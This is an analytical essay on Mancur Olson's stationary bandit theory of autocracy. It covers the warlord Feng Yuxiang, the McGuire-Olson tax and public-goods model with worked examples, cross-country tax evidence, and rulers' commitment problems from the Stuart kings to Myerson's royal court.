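# The stationary bandit: do secure, long-lived rulers protect the people they rule?

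## Olson's argument and what it claims

In political economy, a stationary bandit is a ruler who robs the people of one territory by taxing them year after year, and so has a reason to keep them alive and working. The American economist Mancur Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, used the idea to explain how government can arise without anyone agreeing to it, and why life under a selfish autocrat can be better than life under no government. A roving bandit, by contrast, is an armed man who takes what he can and moves on, with no stake in what his victims produce afterwards.

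If Olson is right, people who live under a ruler they cannot remove have some protection even when the ruler cares nothing for them, because his income depends on their work. It is harder to say how much protection they have or how long it lasts. Olson expected the ruler to supply order and some public works, but also to tax as heavily as he profitably could and to become dangerous whenever he thought he might soon lose power.

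### The house owner and the warlord

Olson traced the theory to two things he had read. The first was Edward Banfield's 1958 study of a poor village in southern Italy. A monarchist there told Banfield that a king owns his country and so looks after it: "Like the owner of a house, when the wiring is wrong, he fixes it." The remark conflicted with Olson's democratic convictions, but he could not deny that an owner gains by making his property productive.

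The other was James Sheridan's 1966 biography of Feng Yuxiang, one of the warlords who divided much of China among themselves in the 1910s and 1920s. Olson described a warlord as someone who conquered a territory with an armed band, appointed himself its lord, taxed the population heavily and kept much of the money. Feng had also hunted down bandits and defeated the army of a famous one, White Wolf. Olson wrote that most people in Feng's domain apparently much preferred him to the roving bandits. This seems odd at first, because a warlord stays and steals every year, while a roving bandit goes away.

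### Why settling down pays

Peaceful order is a public good, meaning that it benefits everyone in a territory once somebody supplies it. Small groups can supply it by agreement. In a hunter-gatherer band of 50 or 100 people, each family gets a large enough share of the gains from peace to make its own effort worthwhile, and everyone notices who fails to cooperate. In a society of a million, a person who takes risks to establish order bears all of those risks himself but gets only about a millionth of the benefit, so everyone leaves the job to others. Olson held that no large society had ever obtained order through an agreement among its members.

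Without order, many thieves compete for the same harvest, and a thief who leaves something behind only leaves it for the next one. The victims lose their goods and their reason to produce more, so output collapses. Soon there is little left to steal, which leaves the bandits poor too.

Suppose now that one bandit becomes strong enough to keep the others out. He then loses revenue when people stop working. If he takes everything, they will stop, but if he takes a known share, they can keep the rest. They therefore plant, save and invest, and the next year he takes his share of a larger total. Because his subjects pay taxes, he has a reason to forbid murder and maiming. He also has a reason to fund other public goods when his share of the extra taxable income they produce covers their cost.

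Olson calls that share an encompassing interest, meaning a stake in a society's total income large enough to affect the holder's choices. An autocrat who collects a third of any extra income has a very large one. A typical American lobby, which Olson reckons represents less than 1% of the country's earning capacity, has almost none, and it can profit from measures that cost the country many times what the lobby gains. The size of the stake also determines, by simple algebra, how far the autocrat raises taxes and how much he spends on public goods.

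So the bandit settles down and becomes a ruler, because he gains more from governing than from plunder. Olson called this "the first blessing of the invisible hand". As evidence, he noted that most people lived under autocrats from the early days of settled farming until about the French Revolution, and that civilisation still advanced. He weakened this point in a footnote, where he conceded that many of the more remarkable advances came in places that were not autocracies, including Athens, the Roman Republic, the north Italian city-states and the seventeenth-century Netherlands.

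Olson's argument explains the motive of a bandit who can already defeat his rivals, but not how he defeats them or how much the fighting harms the population. It also applies only where people produce a surplus, since a bandit otherwise has no motive to rule or protect them. Olson noted that hunter-gatherers had little reason to subjugate their neighbours or keep slaves, because a captive could not produce enough beyond his own subsistence to justify guarding him.

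### The rancher's limits

Olson thought the phrase "predatory state", which some writers use, was misleading. A wolf preys on elk and does nothing for them, while a rancher makes sure that his cattle have water and protection. The comparison is fair, but it should not reassure a ruler's subjects much, since the rancher looks after his cattle for what he can get out of them.

Olson thought the village monarchist was wrong to compare a king with the owner of one house. In his view, an autocrat is like someone who owns all the wealth in a country, including its people's capacity to work, and can charge a monopoly rent on everything. He raises taxes until a further rise would shrink incomes so much that he would collect less. He always has uses for the money. Versailles and the Taj Mahal were expensive, but a ruler's main expenses come from wanting armies, prestige and more land. On Olson's account,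 the Bourbon kings of France and the Habsburg kings of Spain collected all they could.

The argument so far assumes a ruler with a long time horizon, meaning that he counts gains far into the future. How far ahead he looks depends on his patience and his chance of still ruling. An autocrat who cares only about the coming year profits by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it would yield that year. He also profits by repudiating his debts and printing money. If his horizon is short enough, Olson wrote, he becomes a roving bandit again. Even a patient ruler cannot fully reassure his subjects, because no judge can hold him to a promise, so they invest less.

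Succession makes matters worse. An absolute ruler cannot allow any body strong enough to install his successor, because it could also remove him, so nobody can be sure what will follow his death. A recognised heir reduces this uncertainty, which Olson suggested may partly explain why hereditary rule was so common even though a king's son is almost never the ablest person for the job. He concluded that autocracies rarely perform well for more than a generation, and that no long, unbroken line of absolute rulers has respected property and contracts throughout.

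The threat of revolt adds little protection. A subject who joins an uprising bears his own risk but gets a tiny share of the benefit, as does anyone who tries to establish order alone. Olson therefore expected resolute autocrats to survive even while they imposed terrible suffering, and he thought the historical record, from the pharaohs to Saddam Hussein, supported this. In this theory, a subject's safety depends almost entirely on his value to the ruler.

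Olson's last book, *Power and Prosperity*, came out in 2000, after his death. Wikisum's *Power and prosperity*, an anonymous student outline, reduces the book's argument to two causes, which are meant to explain how well a regime protects property and contracts, how much it taxes and what public goods it provides. The first is the regime's chance of survival, together with the weight it gives to the future. The second is the size of its stake in the market, which may be narrow, encompassing or "superencompassing". A superencompassing group earns so much of the society's market income that it gains nothing by redistributing to itself.

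### Feng and White Wolf

The dates are one reason the story of Feng and White Wolf fits the theory less well than Olson implied. According to The China Project's *White Wolf*, Bai Lang, as White Wolf was called in Chinese, became a notable outlaw in 1912 and died in August 1914. *Marshal Feng* (Broomhall 1924), an admiring biography by a missionary editor, prints Feng's army record, which lists him as commanding a brigade in 1913 and 1914, holding a regional post in western Hunan in 1918, and serving as military governor of Shaanxi in 1921. Feng therefore fought White Wolf as an officer of the central government, one commander in a force of at least 12,000 men. He had no territory of his own to tax until four years later, so he cannot have been protecting his tax base.

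White Wolf is also an awkward example of a roving bandit. He had a home base, a gorge near Lushan in Henan province, and a folk song praised him for robbing the rich and helping the poor. The China Project describes an attack in Anhui that killed more than 500 people, most of them officials, merchants, landlords and money-lenders, after he had ordered his men to spare labourers and artisans. The same army massacred Muslims at Taozhou, far to the west in Gansu. The Spectator (1914) reported that May that the troops sent against him were ill-paid and as likely to join him as to fight him. Broomhall wrote that ordinary Chinese feared soldiers as much as brigands, and that the brigands were generally unpaid or disbanded soldiers. Whether a man kept order or looted could therefore depend on whether anybody paid him.

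Feng's career does contain a better illustration, though Olson did not use it. In 1918 Feng took the city of Changde in Hunan. Several armies had occupied it in turn, their soldiers had looted shops, and many businesses had closed. Feng kept his own men in barracks when they were off duty, promised protection and ordered business to resume. He shut the opium shops and gambling dens, fined one morphia dealer $7,000, and stayed for two years. This is close to the sequence in Olson's theory, since competing armies had ruined trade and a single commander then gave shopkeepers a reason to reopen. However, the account comes from Broomhall, who was asking his readers to pray for a Christian general and was not looking for faults.

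Sheridan's biography of Feng, *Chinese Warlord*, gives a more mixed picture. In a review of the book, Chris Hess (2010) reports that Feng often built schools, libraries and roads in the areas he controlled and improved their sanitation, but that he put the army first, and that his policies and taxes were blamed for a horrible famine in Gansu. Sheridan thought Feng's ultimate aim was to preserve his military power. Another reviewer, Gillin, thought that Sheridan generalised too far about warlords and that some of them had a serious interest in civil administration.

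A famine damages the tax base that a stationary bandit has reason to protect. One possible explanation is Olson's point, in another footnote, that when war makes borders uncertain, a ruler's horizon for any particular territory shortens, even if he is sure of ruling somewhere. Although Feng is treated as a model stationary bandit, his posts took him from western Hunan to Shaanxi and then to Henan between 1918 and 1922.

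Feng's motives are also hard to read. He was a Christian convert who talked constantly about the welfare of the common people, and a commander who stops looting out of conviction looks the same to the people he rules as one who does it for the taxes. He had also never been a bandit. Another warlord of the period, Zhang Zongchang, fits the word "bandit" more literally, since the Association for Asian Studies' *A Tale of Two Warlords* lists pickpocket, bouncer and bandit among his early occupations. Olson noticed Feng because he was unusual, "noted for the exceptional extent" to which he suppressed bandits.

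An anecdote chosen in this way can illustrate a mechanism and show that it is possible, but it cannot show how often the mechanism operates or whether revenue motivated the ruler. Better evidence would come from cases in which a ruler's expected tenure or source of income changed while his character stayed the same.

### Forerunners

Parts of the argument are much older than 1993. Olson credited Joseph Schumpeter's "The Crisis of the Tax State", written in Austria-Hungary late in the First World War, with a clear statement that tax receipts fall once rates go too high. Ibn Khaldun, the fourteenth-century North African historian, had sensed the same thing in his *Muqaddimah*. In the 1950s the economic historian Frederic Lane analysed governments as producers of protection and asked who kept the profits. Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan, in *The Power to Tax* (1980), assumed a government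 that maximises revenue and worked out what constitutional limits citizens should want to put on it. Margaret Levi's *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988) describes rulers as taking as much as they can within limits set by their bargaining power, the costs of collection and how heavily they discount the future.

Charles Tilly's 1985 essay on state-making as organised crime is the hardest of these to reconcile with Olson's argument. Tilly compared European states to protection rackets, in which the ruler charges people for safety from dangers that are partly of his own making. Olson's bandit earns his taxes by keeping other thieves away, but if a ruler causes the wars he protects his subjects from, they may be getting very little for their taxes.

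### Four meanings of protection

The claim that a secure ruler protects his subjects can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others. Feng, for example, cleared Changde of looters but also closed its streets to everyone at night.

1. There is less violence than under anarchy. This is the claim Olson argued most confidently, and the comparison is with competing bandits, which is a low bar. The ruler's motive for sparing a subject is the tax that the subject will pay. That motive is weak for people who pay little, and weaker still for people who threaten his hold on power.

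2. Taxation is restrained. It is restrained only by comparison with taking everything. The ruler stops where a higher rate would cost him money, and he can stop there and still leave his people poor.

3. The ruler invests in public goods. He does so where they raise taxable income and his share of the increase covers the bill. A road to market passes that test more easily than care for people too old to work.

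4. The ruler tolerates inquiry and dissent. Olson did not claim this. Free speech enters his article as a right without which democracy cannot last, and he nowhere lists it among the things an autocrat gains by granting. One could try to extend the argument, since new knowledge raises output and output raises revenue. But open discussion also helps people who want a different ruler, and an autocrat may well give up some income to stay in power.

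## The tax rate and public spending a secure ruler would choose

Olson's 1993 article contains no equations, but he offered a mathematical proof to readers who asked for it. Three years later, he and the economist Martin McGuire published a formal version, *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (McGuire and Olson 1996). They modeled a ruler who picks a tax rate and a level of public spending to have as much as possible left over, and compared him with a majority that taxes everyone but also earns a living in the market. McGuire (2001), in *Failures in Governance*, restated the model and added numerical examples.

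### The ruler's two choices

The ruler chooses G, his spending on public goods, and t, the share of income he takes in tax. Both affect how much the country produces.

Potential output, Y(G), is what people would produce if nobody taxed them. It rises with public spending, G, because people produce more when there are police, courts and roads, but each extra unit of spending adds less than the one before. The amount of labour and other private resources stays fixed.

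Taxes discourage some of that production. At tax rate t, people still produce a fraction r(t) of potential output, which equals 1 when there is no tax and falls as the rate rises. Economists call the lost output a deadweight loss because nobody receives it.

Actual income is therefore r(t)·Y(G), and the ruler collects t·r(t)·Y(G). After he has paid for the public goods, he has this much left:

t·r(t)·Y(G) − G

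He can settle the tax rate first, because the rate that makes t·r(t) largest is the same whatever he spends. He stops where the gain from a higher rate equals the loss from a smaller economy:

r(t) + t·r′(t) = 0

Here r′(t) is the slope of r(t), a negative number. The solution is the revenue-maximising tax rate.

He then spends on public goods until the last unit brings back exactly one unit in tax:

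t·r(t)·Y′(G) = 1

Y′(G) is the extra potential output from one more unit of spending. Dividing both sides by t gives the reciprocal rule, r(t)·Y′(G) = 1/t. A ruler who collects a third of national income keeps investing until his last unit of spending raises national income by three units. He turns down a project that costs one unit and would add two, because he would get back only two-thirds of a unit.

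He sets the tax rate by the same rule. The tax condition can also be written −r′(t)/r(t) = 1/t. Suppose again that he collects a third of income, and that he asks for one more dollar from people's existing incomes. If this makes them produce three dollars less, he loses a third of that, which cancels the dollar he gained. He keeps raising the rate until it reaches this point.

### A worked example

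Let r(t) = 1 − t, so that a 10% tax makes people produce 10% less than they could, and let Y(G) = 20√G. The ruler then maximises t(1 − t)·20√G − G.

The product t(1 − t) is largest at t = 1/2, where it equals 1/4. The ruler's net revenue is then 5√G − G, which is largest when √G = 2.5, so he spends 6.25 on public goods. Potential output is 50, and at a 50% tax people produce half of it, or 25. He collects 12.5 in tax and has 6.25 left after this spending. His subjects keep 12.5.

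The welfare optimum is the tax rate and public spending that leave the population as a whole best off, given that taxes discourage production. At this optimum, all the revenue goes on public goods, so G = t(1 − t)·20√G, or √G = 20t(1 − t). After-tax income, (1 − t)·r(t)·Y(G), equals 400t(1 − t)³, which is largest at t = 1/4. Public spending is then 14.06, income is 56.25, and subjects keep 42.2, more than three times what the autocrat leaves them.

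McGuire used 64√G in place of 20√G, which multiplies every amount by 10.24 but leaves the tax rates unchanged.

The lower tax rate raises more money, 14.06 against 12.5, because the extra public spending has made people richer. The autocrat's rate maximises revenue only for a given level of public spending. He could raise the larger amount, but he would have to spend all of it, and he cares about how much is left over.

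Even the welfare optimum is far below what the country could achieve if taxes did no harm. If the government could charge a fixed sum regardless of earnings, it would spend 100 on public goods, output would be 200, and the population would keep 100. An autocrat with the same power would also spend 100, but he could keep the other 100 and leave his subjects nothing.

### Rulers who also earn a living

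A ruling group whose members run farms or businesses loses twice when taxes shrink the economy, once in tax receipts and again in its own earnings. Let F be the fraction of market income that the group earns. Its total share of national income, counting earnings and tax receipts together, is

s = F + (1 − F)t

The group chooses t and G to maximise s·r(t)·Y(G) − G. For an autocrat who earns nothing in the market, F is zero and the problem reduces to the earlier one. With r(t) = 1 − t, the best tax rate for the group is (1 − 2F)/(2(1 − F)), where F is its share of market income. A group that earns a quarter of market income therefore sets a tax rate of one third, and it spends 11.1 on public goods.

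When the ruling group earns 1/3 of market income (F = 1/3), its preferred tax rate falls to 1/4. This raises just enough to pay for the public goods the group wants, with nothing left to hand out. A group that earned 2/5 of market income would prefer a rate of 1/6, but that would raise only 11.6, and the group would want to spend 17.4. It therefore has to settle for a rate that balances the budget, which is again 1/4. McGuire and Olson called such a group super-encompassing, and it treats everyone else as well as it treats itself, even without any goodwill towards them.

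| | Autocrat | Group earning a quarter of market income | Group earning a third or more (same as the welfare optimum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax rate | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Public spending | 6.25 | 11.1 | 14.06 |
| Actual income | 25 | 44.4 | 56.25 |
| Tax revenue | 12.5 | 14.8 | 14.06 |
| Revenue left for the rulers | 6.25 | 3.7 | 0 |
| Earnings people keep after tax | 12.5 | 29.6 | 42.2 |

The 29.6 in the middle column includes the ruling group's own earnings. People outside the group keep 22.2 of it.

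On these figures, replacing a ruler who only taxes with a group that earns a quarter of the country's income makes everyone else much better off, even if the group is a minority and nobody voted for it. But Olson did not conclude that every democracy takes less than a dictatorship. The reciprocal rule quantifies his point about lobbies, since a lobby with 1% of national income has no reason to stop seeking gains for itself until the country loses a hundred times what the lobby gains.

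The result for super-encompassing groups also depends on everyone paying the same tax rate and benefiting from the same public goods. McGuire imagined a "home" people who govern themselves by consensus and also control a colony inside the country's borders, with its own taxes and public goods. He meant this as a first approximation to rule by one ethnic group over another. The home people treat the colony exactly as an autocrat would. They tax it at the revenue-maximising rate and invest there only until the last unit of spending pays for itself in tax. If the colony yields enough revenue, the home people pay no tax.

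In this model, a broad ruling group protects outsiders because it cannot single them out. Actual governments can often do so by region, language or religion.

### Why patience does not close the gap

The autocrat in this model sets high taxes even though he is completely secure, so short-sightedness does not explain them. McGuire (2015), in *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance*, later described this kind of ruler as a king who keeps power indefinitely and spends nothing to keep it. The analysis has no explicit time dimension, so the king cannot be neglecting the future. The figures in the table are what subjects get from a ruler who has no reason to confiscate.

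If the autocrat in the example cut his tax rate from 50% to 40% and left public spending unchanged, income would rise from 25 to 30. His subjects would keep 18 instead of 12.5, a gain of 5.5, but his own revenue would fall from 12.5 to 12. He rejects the cut because he would lose half a unit every year he ruled, and planning further ahead would only increase the total loss.

The ruler values his subjects' income only for the tax it yields. A patient ruler gives full weight to the taxes he will collect in twenty years, so he may well build a road that an impatient one would not. But he ignores the part of the road's benefit that his subjects keep.

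Moving to the welfare optimum would cost the autocrat 6.25 and give his subjects an extra 29.7, so everybody would gain if they paid him a fixed 10 a year to make the move. They would need a way to collect the 10 without discouraging work. They would also need an assurance that he would not take the money and then raise the tax again, and an autocrat can't give one. Even a completely selfish ruler might therefore do better if somebody could hold him to a promise.

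### Which results depend on the functions

The figures of one half, one quarter and one third depend on the functions used in the example. If light taxes do little harm and heavy taxes do a lot, as with r(t) = 1 − t², the autocrat takes about 58% of income, the welfare optimum is a tax of one third, and a group has to earn half of all market income before it stops redistributing to itself.

The results also depend on how productive public spending is. If r(t) is again 1 − t but output rises with G to the power 0.8 instead of with its square root, the autocrat still takes half, while the welfare optimum rises to 40% and the threshold for a super-encompassing group falls to one sixth. When public goods are very productive, even a fairly narrow group wants to spend all its revenue on them.

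Across these three versions, the autocrat's subjects keep between 30% and 34% of what they would keep at the welfare optimum. Three examples do not prove a general result, but they show that the size of the gap does not come from one convenient choice.

In all three, the last unit of public spending has to add 1/s to national income. With the straight line r(t) = 1 − t, the required return is 2 in every column of the table. McGuire wrote that the autocrat stops spending at a higher return than the welfare optimum requires, but his numerical example, which uses the same straight line, gives equal returns. His description fits cases where each extra dollar of tax does more harm as the rate rises. With r(t) = 1 − t², for instance, the autocrat stops at a return of 1.73, while the welfare optimum requires 1.5.

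Other results are more general. An autocrat who wants only revenue always chooses the revenue-maximising rate, and a group with market earnings always prefers a lower one. If taxes discourage production and people can produce nothing without public order, a group always stops redistributing once its share of market income reaches some level below 100%.

The example assumes that output is zero when G is zero, so any ruler who spends anything on order is better than no ruler. The model cannot be evidence that autocracy is better than anarchy, because this assumption guarantees that result.

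The claim that autocrats underinvest in public goods is less certain than the claim that they overtax. McGuire and Olson assumed that people work a fixed amount. When McGuire let people choose how much to work, he found that an autocrat might provide more public capital than a government that redistributes less. Heavy taxation makes public capital less productive, which is a reason to supply less of it. But it can also shrink the tax base so much that the ruler invests more to recover part of the loss, so his subjects may get good roads while paying very high taxes.

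### Do autocrats tax more?

The model predicts that autocracies will collect a larger share of national income in taxes than democracies with similar economies, as long as the democracies represent reasonably broad interests. This prediction is easy to compare with statistics because tax revenue divided by national income equals the model's tax rate, t.

In *An Olsonian puzzle*, Eli Dourado compared 162 countries and found that government spending tended to be higher in those that scored higher on a democracy index. For a country of average wealth, he estimated that a completely autocratic government would spend about 24.5% of national income and a completely democratic one about 37.5%. The association stayed positive when he used tax burdens instead of spending, and when he controlled for income per person.

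A more thorough comparison found a smaller difference. *Do Democracies Have Different Public Policies than Nondemocracies?* (Mulligan, Gil and Sala-i-Martin, 2003) studied 142 countries over 1960–90, accounting for income, population, the share of people over 65, communist rule and British legal origins. It found no systematic difference in economic or social policy between democracies and non-communist autocracies. Government consumption differed somewhat, but the difference was not statistically significant.

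The share of old people may explain part of the disagreement, since pensions are a large part of government budgets and Dourado did not report controlling for age. The two studies also cover different years and use different measures of government. Dourado's 13-point gap is therefore weak evidence that democracy itself raises taxes. But neither study found the higher taxes under autocracy that McGuire and Olson predicted.

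It was also not obvious to everyone that autocrats would collect more tax than democracies. In his 1998 article, *Political Regimes and the Extractive Capacity of Governments*, José Antonio Cheibub asked whether democracies could collect as much tax as dictatorships. His question was about a government's ability to collect tax, whereas Olson's argument is about how much a ruler wants to collect. An autocracy's tax receipts could be low because its ruler is unable to collect more or because he doesn't want to.

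All these comparisons also group very different autocracies together. McGuire and Olson described a secure ruler, but a dictator who expects a coup next month may not bother with an orderly income tax. Magnus Åsblad similarly argued in *Which Dictators Collect Most Taxes?* that tax research contrasting democracies with dictatorships risks ignoring differences within each group. A fairer test of the model would look only at autocrats who had good reason to expect to stay in power.

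### Exactions outside the budget

A defender of the model can reply that autocrats take much of their income in ways that don't appear in tax statistics. If the army conscripts a young man for 2,000 a year when he could earn 10,000 elsewhere, he in effect pays a tax of 8,000 that appears in no budget. A state monopoly that sells salt at three times its cost also taxes everyone who buys salt, even if the government records the money as trading profit.

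In a footnote, Olson credited Stalin with a system of "implicit tax-price discrimination" that let communist regimes take a larger share of output for their own purposes than any earlier regime had. A government that employs nearly everyone and sets wages and prices can take its share before it pays the workers, so it has little need to tax them openly.

This is a good reason to distrust the figures for the Soviet Union. Mulligan and colleagues also questioned whether anyone could measure government purchases or transfers there, and they estimated a separate effect for communist countries, so their finding of no difference concerns the other autocracies. Dourado made his comparison long after the Soviet bloc had collapsed. The prediction could hold only if ordinary autocracies of recent decades hide more than 13% of national income from his measure. Some may do so, especially where the army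 owns businesses or the state sells oil, but assuming that the missing amount is large enough does not confirm the prediction.

Part of what rulers spend on themselves is visible in military budgets. Mulligan and colleagues found that democracies spend about 3 percentage points of national income less on the military than nondemocracies do. They interpreted military spending, along with torture, execution and censorship, as a way for leaders to shut out competitors. Unlike the king in McGuire's model, who spends nothing to stay in power, real autocrats evidently spend a good deal, and their subjects bear that cost too.

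### Taxes that come back as services

One reply is that high taxes do not make people poor if the government returns the money in pensions, schools and hospitals. On this view, the better measure is the revenue that rulers keep for their own purposes, not the tax share. In the worked example, this is a quarter of national income under the autocrat and nothing at the welfare optimum. By that measure, a democracy that collected 37.5% and returned all of it would exploit its citizens less than an autocracy that collected 24.5% and returned half.

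This reply is persuasive about exploitation and fits Olson's main concern, the surplus an autocrat extracts, but it does not explain the tax rates. In the model, the autocrat already taxes at the revenue-maximising rate. If a democracy can collect 37.5% of income without passing that rate, an autocrat in a similar economy should be able to collect at least as much, whatever he does with the money. An autocrat who collects 24.5% either isn't trying to maximise revenue or rules subjects whose output or tax compliance falls sharply at a much lower tax rate.

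The second possibility has some support in the model. McGuire noted that a given level of taxation causes more deadweight loss when people can evade it more easily. People may also pay more willingly when they expect something in return, which would let a government that provides services tax more heavily before its receipts begin to fall. McGuire and Olson ruled this out by giving every kind of government the same r(t).

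Tax collection also needs trained officials, records of who owns what, and courts to settle disputes. *The Origins of State Capacity* treats these as things a government inherits, which limit the tax rates it can choose today. This helps explain why a poor autocracy collects little tax now. But in Olson's theory, a ruler who expects to reign for forty years has a strong reason to build a better tax office, so the theory is incomplete if he does not.

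### Why an absolute ruler might keep his tax office weak

The emperors of imperial China had few formal limits on their power, yet their governments collected little in tax. In *The Paradox of Power* (2019), Debin Ma and Jared Rubin argued that this lack of limits caused the low taxes.

A ruler needs officials to collect taxes, and they need some reason to serve him faithfully. He could pay them well and watch them closely, but if he knows exactly what they own, he can also seize it, and no court will stop him. Officials who expect this will not trust his promise of a good salary.

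One solution is for the ruler to remain ignorant of what his officials collect. If he never builds an administration that can track it, he cannot easily take it from them later. He pays them little, asks them for modest taxes, and lets them keep whatever else they can extract from the population. His weak tax office reassures them that they will keep this money, when they would not believe a promise alone. In this account, a secure ruler might deliberately choose poor administration.

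Ma and Rubin reverse part of Olson's argument. Olson's autocrat collects the most revenue because nobody can restrain him, but Ma and Rubin argue that this lack of restraint keeps an autocrat's revenue low. A ruler subject to law could trust his officials with more, and they could trust him, so he might collect more revenue.

A low official rate may then mean very little to the taxpayer, because he also pays the collector. In one of McGuire's hypothetical examples, corrupt officials add a charge equal to the ruler's tax. The autocrat lowers his official rate from 50% to 25%, which looks moderate on its own, but the total burden on his subjects remains 50%. He also cuts public spending to a quarter of its former level, because he now gets a smaller share of the benefit. His subjects end up with half of what they had under an autocrat with honest collectors.

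Ma and Rubin's evidence comes mainly from one empire, and modern autocracies that collect little tax may do so for other reasons. Testing the idea elsewhere would require figures for what officials take unofficially, and in Ma and Rubin's account the ruler chooses not to gather that information.

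## Patience, insecurity and promises nobody can enforce

The autocrat in McGuire and Olson's model keeps power forever, so he never has to weigh what he could seize today against what he might collect in ten years. Real rulers have to make that choice, and Olson thought it separated a stationary bandit from a roving one.

### When taxing beats seizing

Suppose a farmer owns an estate that would sell for 100 and yields 10 a year. The ruler can tax away half the yield, which brings him 5 now and 5 in every later year he rules. Or he can seize the estate, sell it and spend the 100.

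He counts later payments at less than face value. His discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight he gives to next year's income relative to this year's. Multiplying it by his chance of surviving another year in power gives b, the value to him today of one unit of tax due next year. Steady taxation is then worth

5 + 5b + 5b² + … = 5/(1 − b)

Taxing matches or beats seizing only if the present value of the taxes is at least 100, so b must be at least 0.95. Seizure is often wasteful, because cattle die, tenants run away and buyers pay little for stolen land. If half the value disappears, the ruler gets only 50 by seizing, and a b of 0.90 is enough to deter him.

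Even a b of 0.90 is hard to reach. A ruler with a discount factor of 0.97 is fairly patient. If he has a 0.9 chance of lasting each year, his b is 0.873 and the taxes are worth about 39 to him, so he seizes the estate even though half of it goes to waste. If he were sure of keeping power, the taxes would be worth 167 to him and he would leave the farmer alone. To reach 0.95, he needs a yearly risk of overthrow of about 2%, or an expected reign of nearly fifty years. A ruler who cares about his heir's income as much as his own can count the heir's years too, which is one argument for hereditary succession.

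This calculation assumes that the ruler spends what he seizes. If his officials could run the estate as well as the farmer does, he would collect 10 a year from it instead of 5, and he would seize it however patient he was. If the ruler can keep the estate running, the farmer is protected only if he is much better at farming than the officials are.

His neighbours' fear also gives the estate's owner some protection. If they see the ruler seize the estate, they plant less, hide their cattle or send money abroad, and the ruler collects less tax from them from the next year on. The table shows how much other tax revenue a ruler with a discount factor of 0.97 would have to lose each year for him to spare the estate.

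| Yearly chance of staying in power | b | Value of taxing the estate | Yearly loss of other taxes needed to stop him | The same, if seizure wastes half the estate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.970 | 167 | none | none |
| 0.95 | 0.922 | 64 | 3.1 | none |
| 0.9 | 0.873 | 39 | 8.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.485 | 10 | 96 | 43 |

A ruler with thousands of taxpayers could easily lose 9 a year by frightening them, so he may spare an estate he would have taken if it were the only one. But this deterrent almost disappears when he is in real danger. It is also weak where people already expect confiscation, because they have invested little and he has little revenue left to lose, so their fear can make confiscation more likely.

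### The commitment problem

The farmer's position is worse than the table suggests, because the ruler's chance of survival can change after the farmer has invested, and no judge can hold the ruler to an earlier promise. Economists call this a commitment problem, and it can make both sides poorer.

Suppose an investor could spend 100 to build an estate that would earn him 5 a year after tax. With a discount factor of 0.95, he values that income at 100. Now add a 5% chance each year that a war will make the ruler desperate enough to seize the estate. It is then worth only about 51 to the investor, so he does not build it. The ruler loses 5 a year in tax, even though in nineteen years out of twenty he would have taxed the estate rather than seized it.

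North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, wrote that a ruler can make his promises believable by building a record of keeping them or by accepting rules that prevent him from breaking them. They had very rarely seen a good record suffice, because sooner or later a ruler ran short of money. A record is valuable because it lets a ruler borrow again, so it is worth little to one who is losing a war or has another lender. Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews after Italian merchants had begun to operate on a larger scale, and Philip IV of France took the wealth of the Templars, a military order, in similar circumstances.

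The Stuart kings, who ruled England for most of the seventeenth century, had an especially bad record. In 1617 James I borrowed nearly £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. He paid the first year's interest but refused to return the principal, which his lenders did not get back until 1628. He also sold the title of baronet for £1,095 and promised to limit the number, but he sold more than he had promised, and by 1622 the price had fallen to £220. In 1640 the government of Charles I seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had left in the Tower of London for safety.

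James II's opponents removed him in the Glorious Revolution of 1688, and Parliament then limited what his successors could do alone. The king now needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan, and he could no longer dismiss judges who ruled against him. North and Weingast thought William III kept to the bargain because the English had by then dethroned two kings, so he had to take the threat seriously, and because Parliament gave him enough tax revenue to fight France. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, while interest on long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to 3% in the 1730s. North and Weingast argued that people would not have lent so much more, at falling rates, unless they had come to trust the government.

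The interest rates are the weakest part of this evidence. *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt Britain 1690-1790* (Sussman and Yafeh, 2006) found that rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the revolution, partly because of wars and instability. It also found that British rates moved with Dutch ones, and that Britain paid no less than European countries that protected property less well. Sussman's *Financial Developments in London* cites Gregory Clark's 1996 finding that the return on capital did not change significantly either. *Institutions and Economic Growth in Historical Perspective* (Ogilvie and Carus, 2014) rejected the idea that property rights suddenly became secure in 1688, and added that parliaments of wealthy men have not always been good for growth.

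Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, argued more narrowly that the Stuarts' main problem was that nobody trusted them to respect Parliament's rights, and that Parliament solved it by granting taxes for short periods. James II had received most of his revenue for life. William III got the customs for two successive six-month terms, then for one year, four years and five years. Cox calculated that the revenue Parliament could threaten to cut off, discounted for the time before the threat could take effect, was 7% of the Crown's income under James and 69% under William. Tax receipts, which had averaged £1.53 million a year between 1665 and 1685, had more than doubled by 1695 and tripled by 1700.

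Parliament therefore gave far more money to a king whose funding it could soon stop than to kings it had to trust for life. This finding concerns taxpayers' representatives, not lenders, so the slow fall in interest rates does not count against it. The war with France is a more serious problem, since Parliament might have raised taxes to pay for it under the old rules too. England is also only one country. Still, the sequence is what we would expect if the Stuarts had been poor partly because they could not make binding promises.

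### Why the two sides cannot strike a bargain

Some economists doubt that commitment matters so much. Their argument, known as the political Coase theorem, is that if a policy makes everyone better off, people will find a way to agree on it whoever holds power. In the earlier worked example, the autocrat's subjects would have paid him 10 a year to move to the welfare optimum.

Daron Acemoglu argued in 2003 that such bargains fail because neither side can guarantee that it will keep its promise. A ruler who keeps his power can break his word, and one who gives up power to reassure his subjects cannot make them keep paying. *The Political Coase Theorem* tested the idea in a laboratory and found that people reached better social outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves, even when using them required redistributing political power. The experiment supports the argument, although its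 volunteers gave up much less than a king who hands over his army.

A ruler who cannot commit to keeping his promises also has trouble finding people to fight for him. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, imagined an island whose ruler collects a steady income and must fight challengers who arrive at random. His captains will risk a battle only if they expect pay afterwards, but once he has won he is tempted to keep the money. If he deals with each captain separately, he can cheat a few without the others finding out. The captains know this, so he cannot recruit as many as he would like.

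Myerson's solution is a royal court, where the ruler's main supporters meet regularly. Because they talk to each other, they can treat an unexplained absence as a warning, and a ruler who cheats one of them may lose everyone's support.

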